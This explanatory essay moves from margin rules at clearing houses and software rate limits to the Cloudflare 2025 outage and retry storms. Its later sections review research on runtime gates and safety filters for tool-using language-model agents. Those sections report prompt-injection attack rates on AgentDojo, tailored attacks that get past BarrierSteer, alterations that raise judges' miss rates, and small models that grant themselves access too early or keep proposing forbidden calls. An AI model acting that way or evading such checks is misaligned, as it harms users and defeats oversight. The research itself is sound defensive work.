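Regulators call margins procyclical when they rise in bad times and fall in good ones, in a way that can make a crisis worse. European rules offer clearing houses three main tools against this. A clearing house can add a 25% buffer in calm times and let traders use it up when margins rise. It can give past periods of stress a weight of at least 25% when it calculates the margin. Or it can set a minimum margin based on ten years of prices. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, compares these tools in simulations in its *Consultation paper on review of EMIR RTS on APC margin measures* (2022).

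For example, suppose a trader's required margin under the ordinary model is €4 million in calm markets and €10 million in stressed ones, and the ten-year floor is €6 million.

| Tool | Margin in calm markets | Margin under stress | Extra call when stress arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4.0 million | €10 million | €6.0 million |
| 25% buffer | €5.0 million | €10 million | €5.0 million |
| 25% weight on stress | €5.5 million | €10 million | €4.5 million |
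| Ten-year floor | €6.0 million | €10 million | €4.0 million |

For each million taken off a sudden margin call, the trader has to post an extra million throughout the calm years. If stress comes for one month in ten years, the trader pays for the extra collateral in the other 119 months. During those months, the collateral also covers a larger sudden move. Nasdaq Clearing's margin in 2018 included a 25% buffer, without which it would have covered a change of only about €3.20.

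Murphy and Vause (2021), in *A CBA of APC*, propose comparing such tools by the largest rise in margin over a short period, the ratio between the highest and lowest margin, and the average margin over time, which they use as a measure of cost. They consider only models that still pass a coverage test against past prices. A regulator could then limit how far or how fast margins may rise, and a clearing house could look for the cheapest way to meet that limit.

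Even with these tools, a steep rise in volatility produces large calls. In the example, the margin with a 25% buffer still doubles, and avoiding any extra call would require a 150% buffer. Earlier work that Murphy and Vause cite found that smoothing margins is generally expensive because risk in a crisis is so far above its level in calm times. In 2020, most clearing houses were using at least one of the tools, yet Odabasioglu (2023), in *Procyclicality in Central Counterparty Margin Models*, notes that margin models around the world still reacted severely.

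Clarus' *Record Q1 2026 CCP IM disclosures* (2026) puts initial margin for credit derivatives at major clearing houses at a record $82 billion on 31 March 2026. If a 25% buffer accounted for a fifth of that, it would tie up about $16 billion. If traders gave up one percentage point of return a year by holding safe, easily sold assets, the buffer would cost them about $160 million a year in that market alone.

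Two risk experts at the clearing-house operator ICE argue that the required minimum margin buffers may be needlessly conservative. They warn that the buffers tie up collateral and may discourage firms from using clearing houses, according to *CCP margin buffers too big, research suggests*. Clearing houses compete for business and have a commercial interest in lower requirements, but the concern is reasonable because firms that avoid clearing houses lose their protection against a counterparty's default.

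BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025) makes ten proposals, mostly about information. It proposes that clearing houses give members a tool that calculates the margin on their positions under past crises and other stress scenarios, publish how much their margins rise compared with volatility, and explain when staff may override the model. In the earlier survey, only 46% of intermediaries had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's margin calls in advance.

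The proposals don't set a universal limit on how fast margin may rise. Under the 2012 principles, adequate coverage comes first, and clearing houses should make margins steadier only as far as is "practicable and prudent". So a clearing house will still raise margin if it finds it too small in a crisis, and traders need enough cash in reserve to pay. Better information helps traders decide how much cash to hold, but only for the scenarios that they or the clearing house test.

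## Limits on software load and reports of outages

Software can enforce its own disturbance bound by delaying or rejecting requests that would exceed it, whereas a clearing house can't stop a price from moving. The bound holds without anyone having to predict the sender's behaviour, whether the sender is a person, a faulty program or an AI agent calling an outside tool.

### Rate limits

Most services enforce such a bound with a rate limiter. Imagine a bucket that holds up to 100 tokens and gains 50 a second until it is full. Each request uses up one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fails. In any period of t seconds, the requests that pass can use at most the 100 stored tokens and 50t new ones. In general,

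requests in any period of length t ≤ σ + ρt,

where σ is the largest burst and ρ is the long-run rate. Cruz (1995), in *Quality of Service Guarantees*, calls a limit of this kind an arrival curve. Borys (2012), in *On Bounds on Cumulative Teletraffic Using Min-Plus Convolution*, traces network calculus, the theory of worst-case delays in networks, to two papers that Cruz published in 1991.

Suppose a server behind this limiter handles 80 requests a second and last had an empty queue τ seconds ago. Since then, at most 100 + 50τ requests have arrived and the server has dealt with 80τ, so the backlog is at most 100 − 30τ. It never exceeds 100 requests, and if the server takes them in order, none waits longer than 100/80 = 1.25 seconds. Any backlog clears within about 3.3 seconds of starting to form.

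The limiter makes a sender who submits a large burst wait longer. If one sender submits 1,000 requests at once, the limiter passes 100 immediately and takes 18 seconds to release the rest. Without the limiter, the server would finish all 1,000 in 12.5 seconds, but another sender's request arriving just after the burst would also wait 12.5 seconds, instead of 1.25.

Keeping waits short also requires the server's owner to provide extra capacity. To keep every wait below 0.1 seconds with bursts of 100 requests, the server must be able to handle 1,000 requests a second. The limiter never lets through more than 50 a second for long, so at least 95% of that capacity is idle on average.

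The guarantee also depends on the server's speed. If a fault slows it to 40 requests a second, the backlog can grow by ten requests every second even if every sender obeys the limit. And a limiter that counts requests doesn't limit work, because one request for a large report can take as much computing as a thousand small ones.

### Limits on processor time and power

Grid operators may set a similar bound on how fast a data centre's total power demand changes. Demand can swing sharply in a data centre that trains AI models, because thousands of processors start and stop work together. *EasyRider* (2026) applies the limit to each rack of machines separately. If no rack changes its demand by more than 1% of its rated power per second, the whole data centre can't exceed 1% per second either. This holds even if all the racks change together, whereas the reserve in the earlier example of 100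 programs sharing a computer required the programs to be independent.

A cap on total power slows some work down, and the operator can choose which work. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes tests on a server running a user-facing application alongside a background job. Capping the whole server at 210 watts made the application's slowest responses 35% slower. With a controller that throttled virtual machines individually under a 230-watt cap, the background job took 28% longer.

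Some enforced limits may not be worth having. *CPU-Limits kill Performance* (2025) argues that strict caps on each program's processor time harm services that must respond quickly, and that operators wrongly believe the caps are essential for safety.

### Barrier functions for queues

A rate limiter resembles a safety filter because it changes a sender's requests only when they would exceed the limit. However, it applies the same rule whether the server's queue is full or empty, while a barrier condition would become stricter as the queue grew.

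Chen, Li and colleagues come closest to using a barrier function in this way in *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026). They simulate a service, such as a ride-hailing platform, whose users wait outside until the controller admits them to a service queue. The barrier function is h = q_max − q, where q is the length of that queue. The controller sets the admission rate and the price to maximise revenue subject to the barrier condition. Admissions change h immediately, but the price affects it only through the number of people who give up waiting, so Chen and colleagues use a version of the condition that involves the second derivative of h.

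The controller measures only how many users are waiting, arriving and leaving, not how sensitive the waiting users are to price, so it satisfies the condition for the worst mix of users consistent with those totals. The disturbance bound therefore comes from current measurements and the assumption that the designer knows how each type of user reacts to price. Chen and colleagues also treat the total arrival rate as known, and they clip the simulated arrivals to keep that rate bounded.

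Protecting the service queue is the easier part of the task, because with admissions at zero the queue can only shrink, whatever the demand. Under heavy demand, the controller kept the queue within its limit, but the number of people waiting for admission grew. In these simulations, users leave only because of the price, never because they have waited too long, so the results probably understate the harm caused by delaying admission.

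Chen and colleagues measure the effect on revenue of a different constraint, a limit on the share of users whom the price drives away. Revenue was lowest with the tightest limit, 0.2. With a limit of 0.6, it was higher than under ordinary surge pricing, which raises the price as the queue grows. They don't compare the robust controller with one that knows the mix of users, so the revenue lost to robustness itself remains unmeasured.

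*Real-Time In-Domain Congestion Control for the LWR Traffic Model* (2026) uses a barrier function to keep traffic density on a road below a limit. Nobody knows how many cars will join from the ramp, so the controller may relax the barrier condition at a penalty. This ensures that the controller always has a solution, but it can't guarantee that density stays below the limit whenever it relaxes the condition.

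In *Resource-Aware Rate-Adaptive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions and Real-Time Guarantees*, Domenighini, Pazzaglia and colleagues consider several controllers that share a processor. Barrier functions protect the controlled systems, while a separate scheduling limit prevents the controllers from overloading the processor. *SafeSlice* (2025) describes a filter for mobile networks that replaces an action likely to cause excessive delay with the nearest acceptable one, but the filter does not use a barrier function.

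No barrier-function studies seem to have been published on cloud autoscaling, language model serving, packet network congestion, processor heat, cooling or power caps. Operators usually rely on capping and throttling to manage power, as *Multi-Scale Datacenter Power Modulation* (2026) describes.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

An enforced limit can itself cause a failure if the software does not respond sensibly when it reaches the limit. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management component scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The component reads a file of "features", the traits its machine-learning model uses. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because bots change tactics quickly.

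According to Cloudflare (2025), the component allowed at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The limit existed because the software reserves memory for the features in advance. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file didn't specify a database, so it now returned duplicate entries from those tables. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the count must have more than tripled to pass 200.

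The newest version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software crashed when it tried to load the oversized file, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots blocked real people too.

At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. This made engineers suspect an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

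A limit of more than three times normal use is generous if the file grows because engineers gradually add features. But the duplicates depended on the structure of a database, not on how many features anyone wanted, and past file sizes gave no information about that structure. At one file every five minutes, a year would have produced about 105,000 records. If none had been near 200, the conformal rule would have put the chance of the next file exceeding 200 at about one in 100,000. That estimate assumes that the next file will resemble the old ones, and the change in permissions broke that assumption.

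More machines wouldn't have helped either, because they would all have received the same file.

It would have been safer for the software to reject the oversized file, keep using the previous one and alert an engineer. Bot scores from a slightly old file would have been somewhat less accurate, but that is a small loss compared with three hours of error pages. Engineers eventually restored an earlier file by hand. The software could also have continued without bot scores, as long as websites treated a missing score as unknown rather than as evidence of a bot.

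Cloudflare's planned changes include checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and adding more switches that turn off a feature everywhere. Sending each new file to a few machines first would also have limited the damage, but the network would then respond more slowly to new bots.

### Retry storms

After the file was restored, people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard all tried again. The backlog and repeated attempts overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30, when engineers increased its capacity.

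Most software repeats a request that fails. This works well when failures are isolated, but it makes overload worse. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and users send 400 new ones a second. If no answer arrives within five seconds, the user's software sends the request again, up to three times. If the server stalls for 30 seconds, the repeated requests raise the arrival rate from 400 to 1,600 a second, and 36,000 requests are waiting by the end of the stall.

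When the server resumes, a new request waits 36 seconds, and by then the user's software has long since stopped waiting for that attempt. The server is working at full speed, but almost every answer arrives too late. Each of the 400 new requests a second therefore still leads to four attempts, and the queue keeps growing although the original fault is gone. The small-gain theorem applies to this kind of feedback loop, in which failures add load and the added load causes more failures.

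To stop it, the operator has to cut new requests below 250 a second, because four times 250 is the server's capacity. The operator then turns away nearly 40% of users, although the server could normally handle two and a half times as many users as it has. Even at 240 new requests a second, the backlog shrinks by only 40 requests a second. It takes about 13 minutes to fall below 5,000, and only then do answers arrive in time again.

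Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove the general rule. If the load is below the server's normal capacity divided by the largest possible amplification, the system always recovers once the trigger has gone. When retries are the only source of amplification, the rule gives these limits:

| Retries allowed | Most copies of one request | Load that always recovers, as a share of capacity |
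|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 6 | 17% |
| No limit | No limit | 0% |

Retries multiply when services depend on each other. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer retries three times, the last server may receive 64 copies. It would then have to run below 1.6% of its capacity to guarantee recovery.

Brooker (2021) points out that retries reduce the error rate on ordinary days but turn small outages into retry storms. An operator who watches only the daily error rate may therefore conclude that more retries are better.

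Shortening a server's queue can be a cheaper remedy than running the server at a quarter of its capacity. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, with a five-second timeout and five retries. They then raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. In the half hour after this surge, the server recovered if its queue had room for 35 requests but not if it had room for 150.

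The difference follows from the timeout. When a queue of 150 is full, requests wait 15 seconds and the answers come too late. With a full queue of 35, the wait is only 3.5 seconds, so every accepted request is answered in time, and the server clears ten requests a second while only five new ones arrive. The shorter queue refuses more requests immediately, which keeps the wait short enough for the rest.

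Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), reproduced the collapse on an emulated service that runs on Amazon's infrastructure. Retries made up a 20% larger share of requests on that service than in the simulation. A limit that only just works in the simulation could therefore fail in practice.

### Metastable failures

A retry storm is one form of metastable failure, a term Bronson and colleagues introduced in 2021 for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has disappeared. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for further examples. They studied 22 failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter that they describe from inside the company. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents, and the longest lasted over three days. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs.

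The Twitter failure involved a loss of capacity rather than extra requests. Engineers raised the load on a service to test it. As requests piled up, the software spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory, and less on handling requests, so even more piled up. The engineers cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the success rate kept falling and recovered only when they restarted the service. The service could no longer handle a load that had been safe an hour earlier, so a fixed rate limit at that level would not have ended the failure.

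Huang and colleagues also caused a retry storm in a database running on three servers by temporarily reducing the main server's processing power. Clients were sending about 6,200 requests a second and retried up to four times.

| Requests per second | Cut in processing power | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 s | Never recovered |
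| 4,200 | 80% | 10 s | Recovered |

In the run that failed, useful work fell by about 90% and stayed there. Making the cut one second longer or two percentage points deeper turned a brief slowdown into permanent failure, although Huang and colleagues show only one run of each setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain. This sensitivity resembles that of the robust filter, which failed without limit when the disturbance slightly exceeded δ. A disturbance bound for this system would have to limit both the size and the duration of the cut. With 30% less load, the system survived the same cut, but a longer or deeper one might still have caused a collapse.

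### What outage reports can show

Each of these reports shows that a bound failed, but not how often such bounds fail. Companies publish reports on serious outages but rarely on the days when a limit worked. Isaacs and colleagues say that defences such as timeouts, retries and queue limits stop or soften the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, but they give no count. The 22 incidents could therefore be the exceptions among a thousand dangerous overloads or a million.

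The sample is also uneven. Large cloud providers publish more reports because many paying customers demand explanations. Where a report lacked detail, Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement. They attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to metastable failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported outages. Their share of these outages makes them important to prevent, but it isn't the probability that a particular service will have one.

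Cloudflare's record doesn't supply a rate either. Before this outage, the company had gone more than six years without one that stopped most of its core traffic. It then had another outage less than three weeks later, on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service. Clearing houses count how often losses exceed their margins, including the many times when nobody defaults. If cloud companies published how often their limits took effect and what happened next, engineers could estimate coverage in a similar way.

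### The cost of spare capacity

Companies often accept the risk of a metastable failure because avoiding it would waste equipment. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. To be safe without the cache, the company would need ten such databases, nine of which would normally be unnecessary.

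One database cluster in the survey was running at 10% to 30% of its capacity when a surge of resource-intensive operations hit it. It recovered by itself once the surge ended, but this safety margin required leaving 70% to 90% of the cluster's capacity idle in normal times.

Better estimates can sometimes reduce both the reserve and the number of failures. At Google, an automatic system called Autopilot cut the unused share of reserved resources from 46% to 23%, according to *Auto-Scaling and Capacity Planning*. The same work therefore needs about 30% less reserved capacity. Severe failures from lack of memory also fell to a tenth of their former level, which suggests the old margins were often too large for some programs and too small for others.

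The reserve a company needs also depends on how quickly it can add machines, just as a car's safe following distance depends on its reaction time. *Auto-Scaling and Capacity Planning* puts this delay at two to five minutes for a common method and about one minute for a newer one. If demand grows each minute by 5% of current capacity, a five-minute delay requires a 25% reserve and a one-minute delay requires 5%.

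Power margins limit how many machines a building can run, even when it has room for more. *KEA* (2021) describes how Microsoft set a fairly cautious cap on the power of its servers, which freed about 10 megawatts for additional machines. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), operators initially limited each AI processor to 960 watts. Raising the limit to 1,020 watts improved performance by 2% to 3%, so the original margin had reduced performance by about that much.

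With the higher limit, a rack's power use was above its budget in about 30% of measurements. The operators relied partly on high and low power use averaging out over time and between racks. But when one training job occupies most of the cluster, its processors speed up and slow down together. To limit the resulting swings in power use, the operators' software runs meaningless calculations during lulls.

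## Experiments with language-model agents

A rate limiter controls how often an AI agent calls a tool, but a single call can delete a database or pay the wrong person. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) propose a safety filter that restricts which calls an agent can make. The agent is a large language model that reads a goal in plain language, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. Nobody can write equations for how the model chooses, and its owner may replace it within months.

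Baheri and Wei treat the language model as an unknown controller and the software around it as the system. The filter has to work for any controller, including an adversarial one. The disturbance is the software's response to each call, which remains uncertain.

### A filter between the agent and its tools

An agent's transcript keeps growing, so engineers replace it with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has write access and whether it is in a protected folder. Each combination of answers is a state. Engineers also sort the possible tool calls into a few types, such as "read" and "delete", and add a halt action that ends the task and hands control to a person. The filter is a table of the actions permitted in each state.

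A state is unsafe if the agent has already made an irreversible, harmful call. There is no distance to a boundary, so the designer instead requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T calls to stay below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

If engineers knew how likely each outcome of each call was, they could calculate this risk exactly. They have only logs, so Baheri and Wei surround the logged frequencies with a confidence set. For a call with m possible outcomes and n logged results, the set contains every list of probabilities whose differences from the logged frequencies add up to at most

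r = √((2/n) · ln((2^m − 2)R/p)).

R is the number of combinations of state and call, and p is the accepted chance that at least one confidence set misses the true probabilities. The radius r shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

The risk calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let V_k(s) be the highest possible risk in state s with k calls left. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. With no calls left, it is also 0 in every other state. Otherwise

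V_k(s) = max over a, max over q, of Σ q(s′)V_{k−1}(s′),

where a ranges over the actions the filter permits in s, q over the probabilities in the confidence set for a, and s′ over the possible next states. The first maximum assumes the most harmful agent and the second the most harmful software that the logs can't rule out. To find the second, the program moves up to r/2 of probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

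Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the harmful one never appears in 4,000 records. With R = 100 and p = 0.05, r is 0.064, so the calculation allows up to a 3.2% chance of harm per call. An agent that makes the call ten times would then have up to a 28% chance of causing harm. Bringing the ten-call figure below 5% would take nearly 160,000 records with no harmful outcome. The formula's bound is very loose for rare outcomes. For the same 4,000 records, an exact calculation at the same confidence gives a bound of 0.19% per call, or 1.9% for ten calls.

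The logs come from an agent that reacted to earlier results, so the number of records for a call may depend on what those records contain. To avoid bias, Baheri and Wei fix n before looking at the logs and use only the first n results for each call. If a call has fewer than n results, its confidence set contains every possible list of probabilities for its outcomes. An untried call therefore counts as dangerous if it could lead to harm.

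To build the filter, their program starts by permitting everything and forbids one action at a time until the calculated risk is within the budget. It gives priority to actions whose removal reduces risk a lot and that a competent agent rarely needs. The procedure always finds a filter that meets the budget, because halting immediately carries no risk, but a filter that permits only halting would be useless.

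### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where they could calculate the true risk. The central nine squares were unsafe, and each move had a 16% chance of going wrong. The agent had 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. Without a filter, the worst possible agent was almost certain to enter an unsafe square.

The experiment used 100 separately generated sets of logs at each of two sizes, with a new filter built from each set and a risk budget of 10%. The true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified risk.

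| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The certified risk was about nine times the true risk with the larger logs and nearly 40 times with the smaller ones. A bound this loose would rarely fail even if its stated confidence of 95% were somewhat wrong. The caution also restricted the agent, since one filter built from 12,000 episodes blocked 50.5% of the combinations of state and action, compared with 25.5% if the program could have used every record.

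The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to change a file in a protected folder, but only after getting confirmation. The agent could cause harm in two ways: by giving itself access too early and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did either. The limit was ten calls and the risk budget was 5%.

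The filter forbade only four of the 96 combinations of state and action (4.2%). A simple rule that forbade every combination with fewer than ten records was also safe but ruled out 80.2%. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact forbade nothing, and the worst possible agent then caused harm every time. A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks with any of these filters, so the count rule's extra restrictions would matter only for an agent that needed to do something unusual.

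The same filter then ran with seven controllers: the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, each at two levels of randomness in its replies. Some episodes included attempts to manipulate the agent. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. Baheri and Wei give details for five of the controllers.

| Controller | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
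|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, more random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The filter helped the 3-billion-parameter model succeed more often because it blocked bad calls and let the model try again, halting the task only at the fourth refusal in a row. This model tended to give itself access before asking for confirmation, but after a refusal it went back and got the confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the filter halted the task.

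Each controller caused no harm in 150 episodes, so its true rate of harm is below about 2% with 95% confidence. But the episodes provide little evidence about the statistical part of the method. The certified risk was 0.00, and any permitted call with harm among its possible outcomes would have added a few per cent, so the permitted calls seem to have had no possible route to harm. In that case the filter's safety came from the engineers' lists of what each call can do, not from the estimated probabilities.

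### Unlisted outcomes, hidden history and other programs

Engineers have to list the possible outcomes of every call in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if they leave one out, though listing extra outcomes only makes the filter more cautious. Baheri and Wei wrote both the simulated file system and the lists, so the two matched. Real tools can have effects that nobody listed, and an agent more capable than these small models may be more likely to find them.

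The method also assumes that the current state and call alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. Suppose these probabilities also depend on hidden history, and that they differ between any two histories by a total of at most η. Baheri and Wei prove that this adds at most Tη/2 to the risk over T calls. With ten calls and a 5% risk limit, η can be at most 0.01, even if the rest of the certified risk is zero.

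They also tested the logs for hidden dependence by checking whether the outcome of a call varied with the previous state. In the file system, the largest difference was 0.08. Chance could produce a difference of up to 0.20, so the test found no evidence of dependence. But it couldn't rule out a true difference of 0.08, which could raise the risk by as much as 40 percentage points. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing the 0.20 limit to 0.01 would take about 400 times as many logs, or 1.6 million episodes.

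The test detected a mistake that Baheri and Wei introduced deliberately. When they removed the fact used to record confirmation, four of the seven combinations they could test showed dependence on the past. However, the test examines only one step of history and only the calls that appear in the logs. Baheri and Wei conclude that it can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but not that it is adequate.

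The allowance Tη/2 is a worst case. If no permitted call has a listed route to harm, changing the probabilities makes no difference, so hidden history adds no risk as long as the lists are complete. Hidden history matters for agents that must take some risk to be useful, such as one that has to overwrite files to do its job.

Hidden dependence is likely when other programs change the same files. Suppose a backup job runs for one hour a day, and 20% of write calls during that hour destroy someone else's work, while none do at other times. Logs spread evenly over the day would show this outcome in 0.8% of write calls, but an agent working during the backup would face a 20% risk per call. Here η is 0.4, and the allowance for ten calls exceeds 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Engineers could record in the state whether the backup is running, but only if they knew that it mattered.

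Other programs may also react to the agent. For example, a second agent might start restoring files that the first one deletes. The certificate holds only if the software responds the same way whichever agent makes the call, so such a policy-induced shift can invalidate it. Engineers can sometimes enforce this assumption, much as a rate limiter enforces a limit on load. They can lock the files while the agent works, which makes other programs wait, or give the agent a private copy and have someone check the changes before merging them.

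### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a gate that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. Ray proves that enforcing a rule without ever blocking an agent that obeys it requires two things. Every violation must happen at a definite call, and the gate must be able to recognise that call from the calls already made. A daily spending limit and a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws permission both meet these conditions. A rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed does not. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it.

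No program can always work out in advance whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rules use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. Ray gives a class of rules with counters that only rise, as in a spending limit, for which a program can always work this out.

Other rules, such as a ban on sending private information to strangers, depend on meaning. To enforce them, a gate needs a judge, usually another language model, to score how risky each call is. Engineers can choose the blocking threshold with a version of the conformal method, using the scores of known violations. To keep the risk of missing a violation below 5% over a task of ten calls, the gate may miss at most 0.5% of violations per call. This requires at least 199 recorded violations, because with fewer the method can guarantee the target only by blocking every call.

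Ray tried this for single calls with 23 judges and 35 known violations, using half of the violations to set the threshold in each trial. With a target of 5%, every gate blocked everything. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

The guarantee weakens if someone can alter the text that the judge reads. Over H calls, the risk rises by at most H times the largest increase in the miss rate. As with input-to-state safety, the guarantee degrades as the disturbance grows, but it degrades quickly. Over ten calls, a ten-point increase in the miss rate could raise the risk by up to 100 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. In Ray's test of one such alteration, the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 points.

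### When blocking changes the next call

Recorded runs without a gate don't show what an agent does after a refusal. Ray gives an example of two systems that behave identically without a gate. In both, half of the first calls are violations, the judge can't tell which, and every second call is harmless if the gate allows the first. A gate that must prevent every violation therefore has to block every first call in both systems.

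After a refusal, the first agent does nothing harmful, so the gate can allow its second call. The second agent proposes a new violation half the time, so the gate has to block its second call too. On average, the gate blocks 0.5 harmless calls per task in the first system and 1 in the second. No amount of data from ungated runs can show which system an engineer has, because both systems produce the same data without the gate.

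Ray therefore also reran an agent on AgentDojo with gates in place. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which the agent reads untrustworthy text. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model and ran 949 episodes with each gate.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Episodes with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
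| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most of the harm but reduced completed tasks by nearly a third. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light gate reduced completed tasks only slightly, but its overall effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five succeeded only with it. Those five could easily come from variation in the agent's behaviour between runs, since 45 attacks succeeded in the first ungated run of the same episodes and 38 in the second. Ray overstates the evidence by taking the five as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. The example of the two systems doesn't depend on them.

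Baheri and Wei avoid this problem because their worst case covers every possible reaction to a refusal. A calibrated gate depends on the agent's future violations resembling the recorded ones, while their filter depends only on the tools responding as they did before. This assumption is easier to justify for a file system that nobody else is using than for a website whose owner changes it every week.

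### Recovery instead of refusal

A filter that halts an agent or blocks its actions is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with one that leads away from danger.

ReGuard uses a margin ℓ, which is positive when the system is safe and negative when it has failed. The value of a situation is the smallest ℓ that the system would reach if the agent did its best to stay safe from then on. If this value is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates the value that would follow each proposed action and takes over when the estimate is zero or below.

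For a shopping agent, ℓ can be the user's budget minus the total in the cart. Suppose the cart holds ten items at $9 each, the budget is $50 and the agent has five steps left before checkout. It can remove five items and finish at $45. If it wastes one step, the lowest total it can reach is $54, so it can no longer meet the budget, even though it hasn't bought anything yet. A guardrail that checks only the next step would detect the problem too late to prevent it.

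Pandya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to estimate these values by trial and error in simulators. In the main test, a car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model received a text description of the scene. When ReGuard chose every steering action, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with access to the exact positions succeeded in 85.2% of runs, and the best of five general-purpose language models without special training succeeded in 39.5%.

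ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover when used as a monitor. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee and note that the method needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful.

The experiments also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that could only stop the car. The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and a real moving car can't stop instantly. It didn't help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a good recovery controller didn't help much either, because the guardrail's monitor looked one step ahead and raised the alarm too late for the car to steer away.

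In the shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart within budget in seven of eight cases, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also stayed within budget in seven, without special training. Eight cases are too few to conclude much from the difference.

In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, but this required advice at 62% of steps. When the driver followed only urgent warnings, the failure rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. A real system would probably do worse, because the experimenters gave ReGuard the correct steering action and it only had to persuade the driver to take it.

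### Barrier functions inside text generation

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply a barrier function to a language model's internal states while it writes. They train a classifier to separate the states that accompany safe text from those that accompany harmful text, and use its output as h. When a state falls on the harmful side, their method, BarrierSteer, makes the smallest change to it that satisfies the barrier condition.

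The theorem has no disturbance term. It assumes that the change in the internal state from one word fragment to the next is a good local model of how the state moves, and that the classifier has learned the right boundary. Errors in either assumption act as disturbances, and nobody has bounded them.

In tests on four models, standard attacks produced harmful text in 6% to 51% of attempts without BarrierSteer and in at most 1.3% with it. Attacks tailored to get around defences still succeeded in 1.6% to 53% of attempts, depending on the model. On the smallest model, making the correction a hundred times stronger cut the success rate of tailored attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%. But the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

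Tran and colleagues say the default setting preserves usefulness. That holds for most of their results, but the smallest model's score on school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The score was equally low with a correction ten times weaker, so reducing the strength doesn't seem to help.

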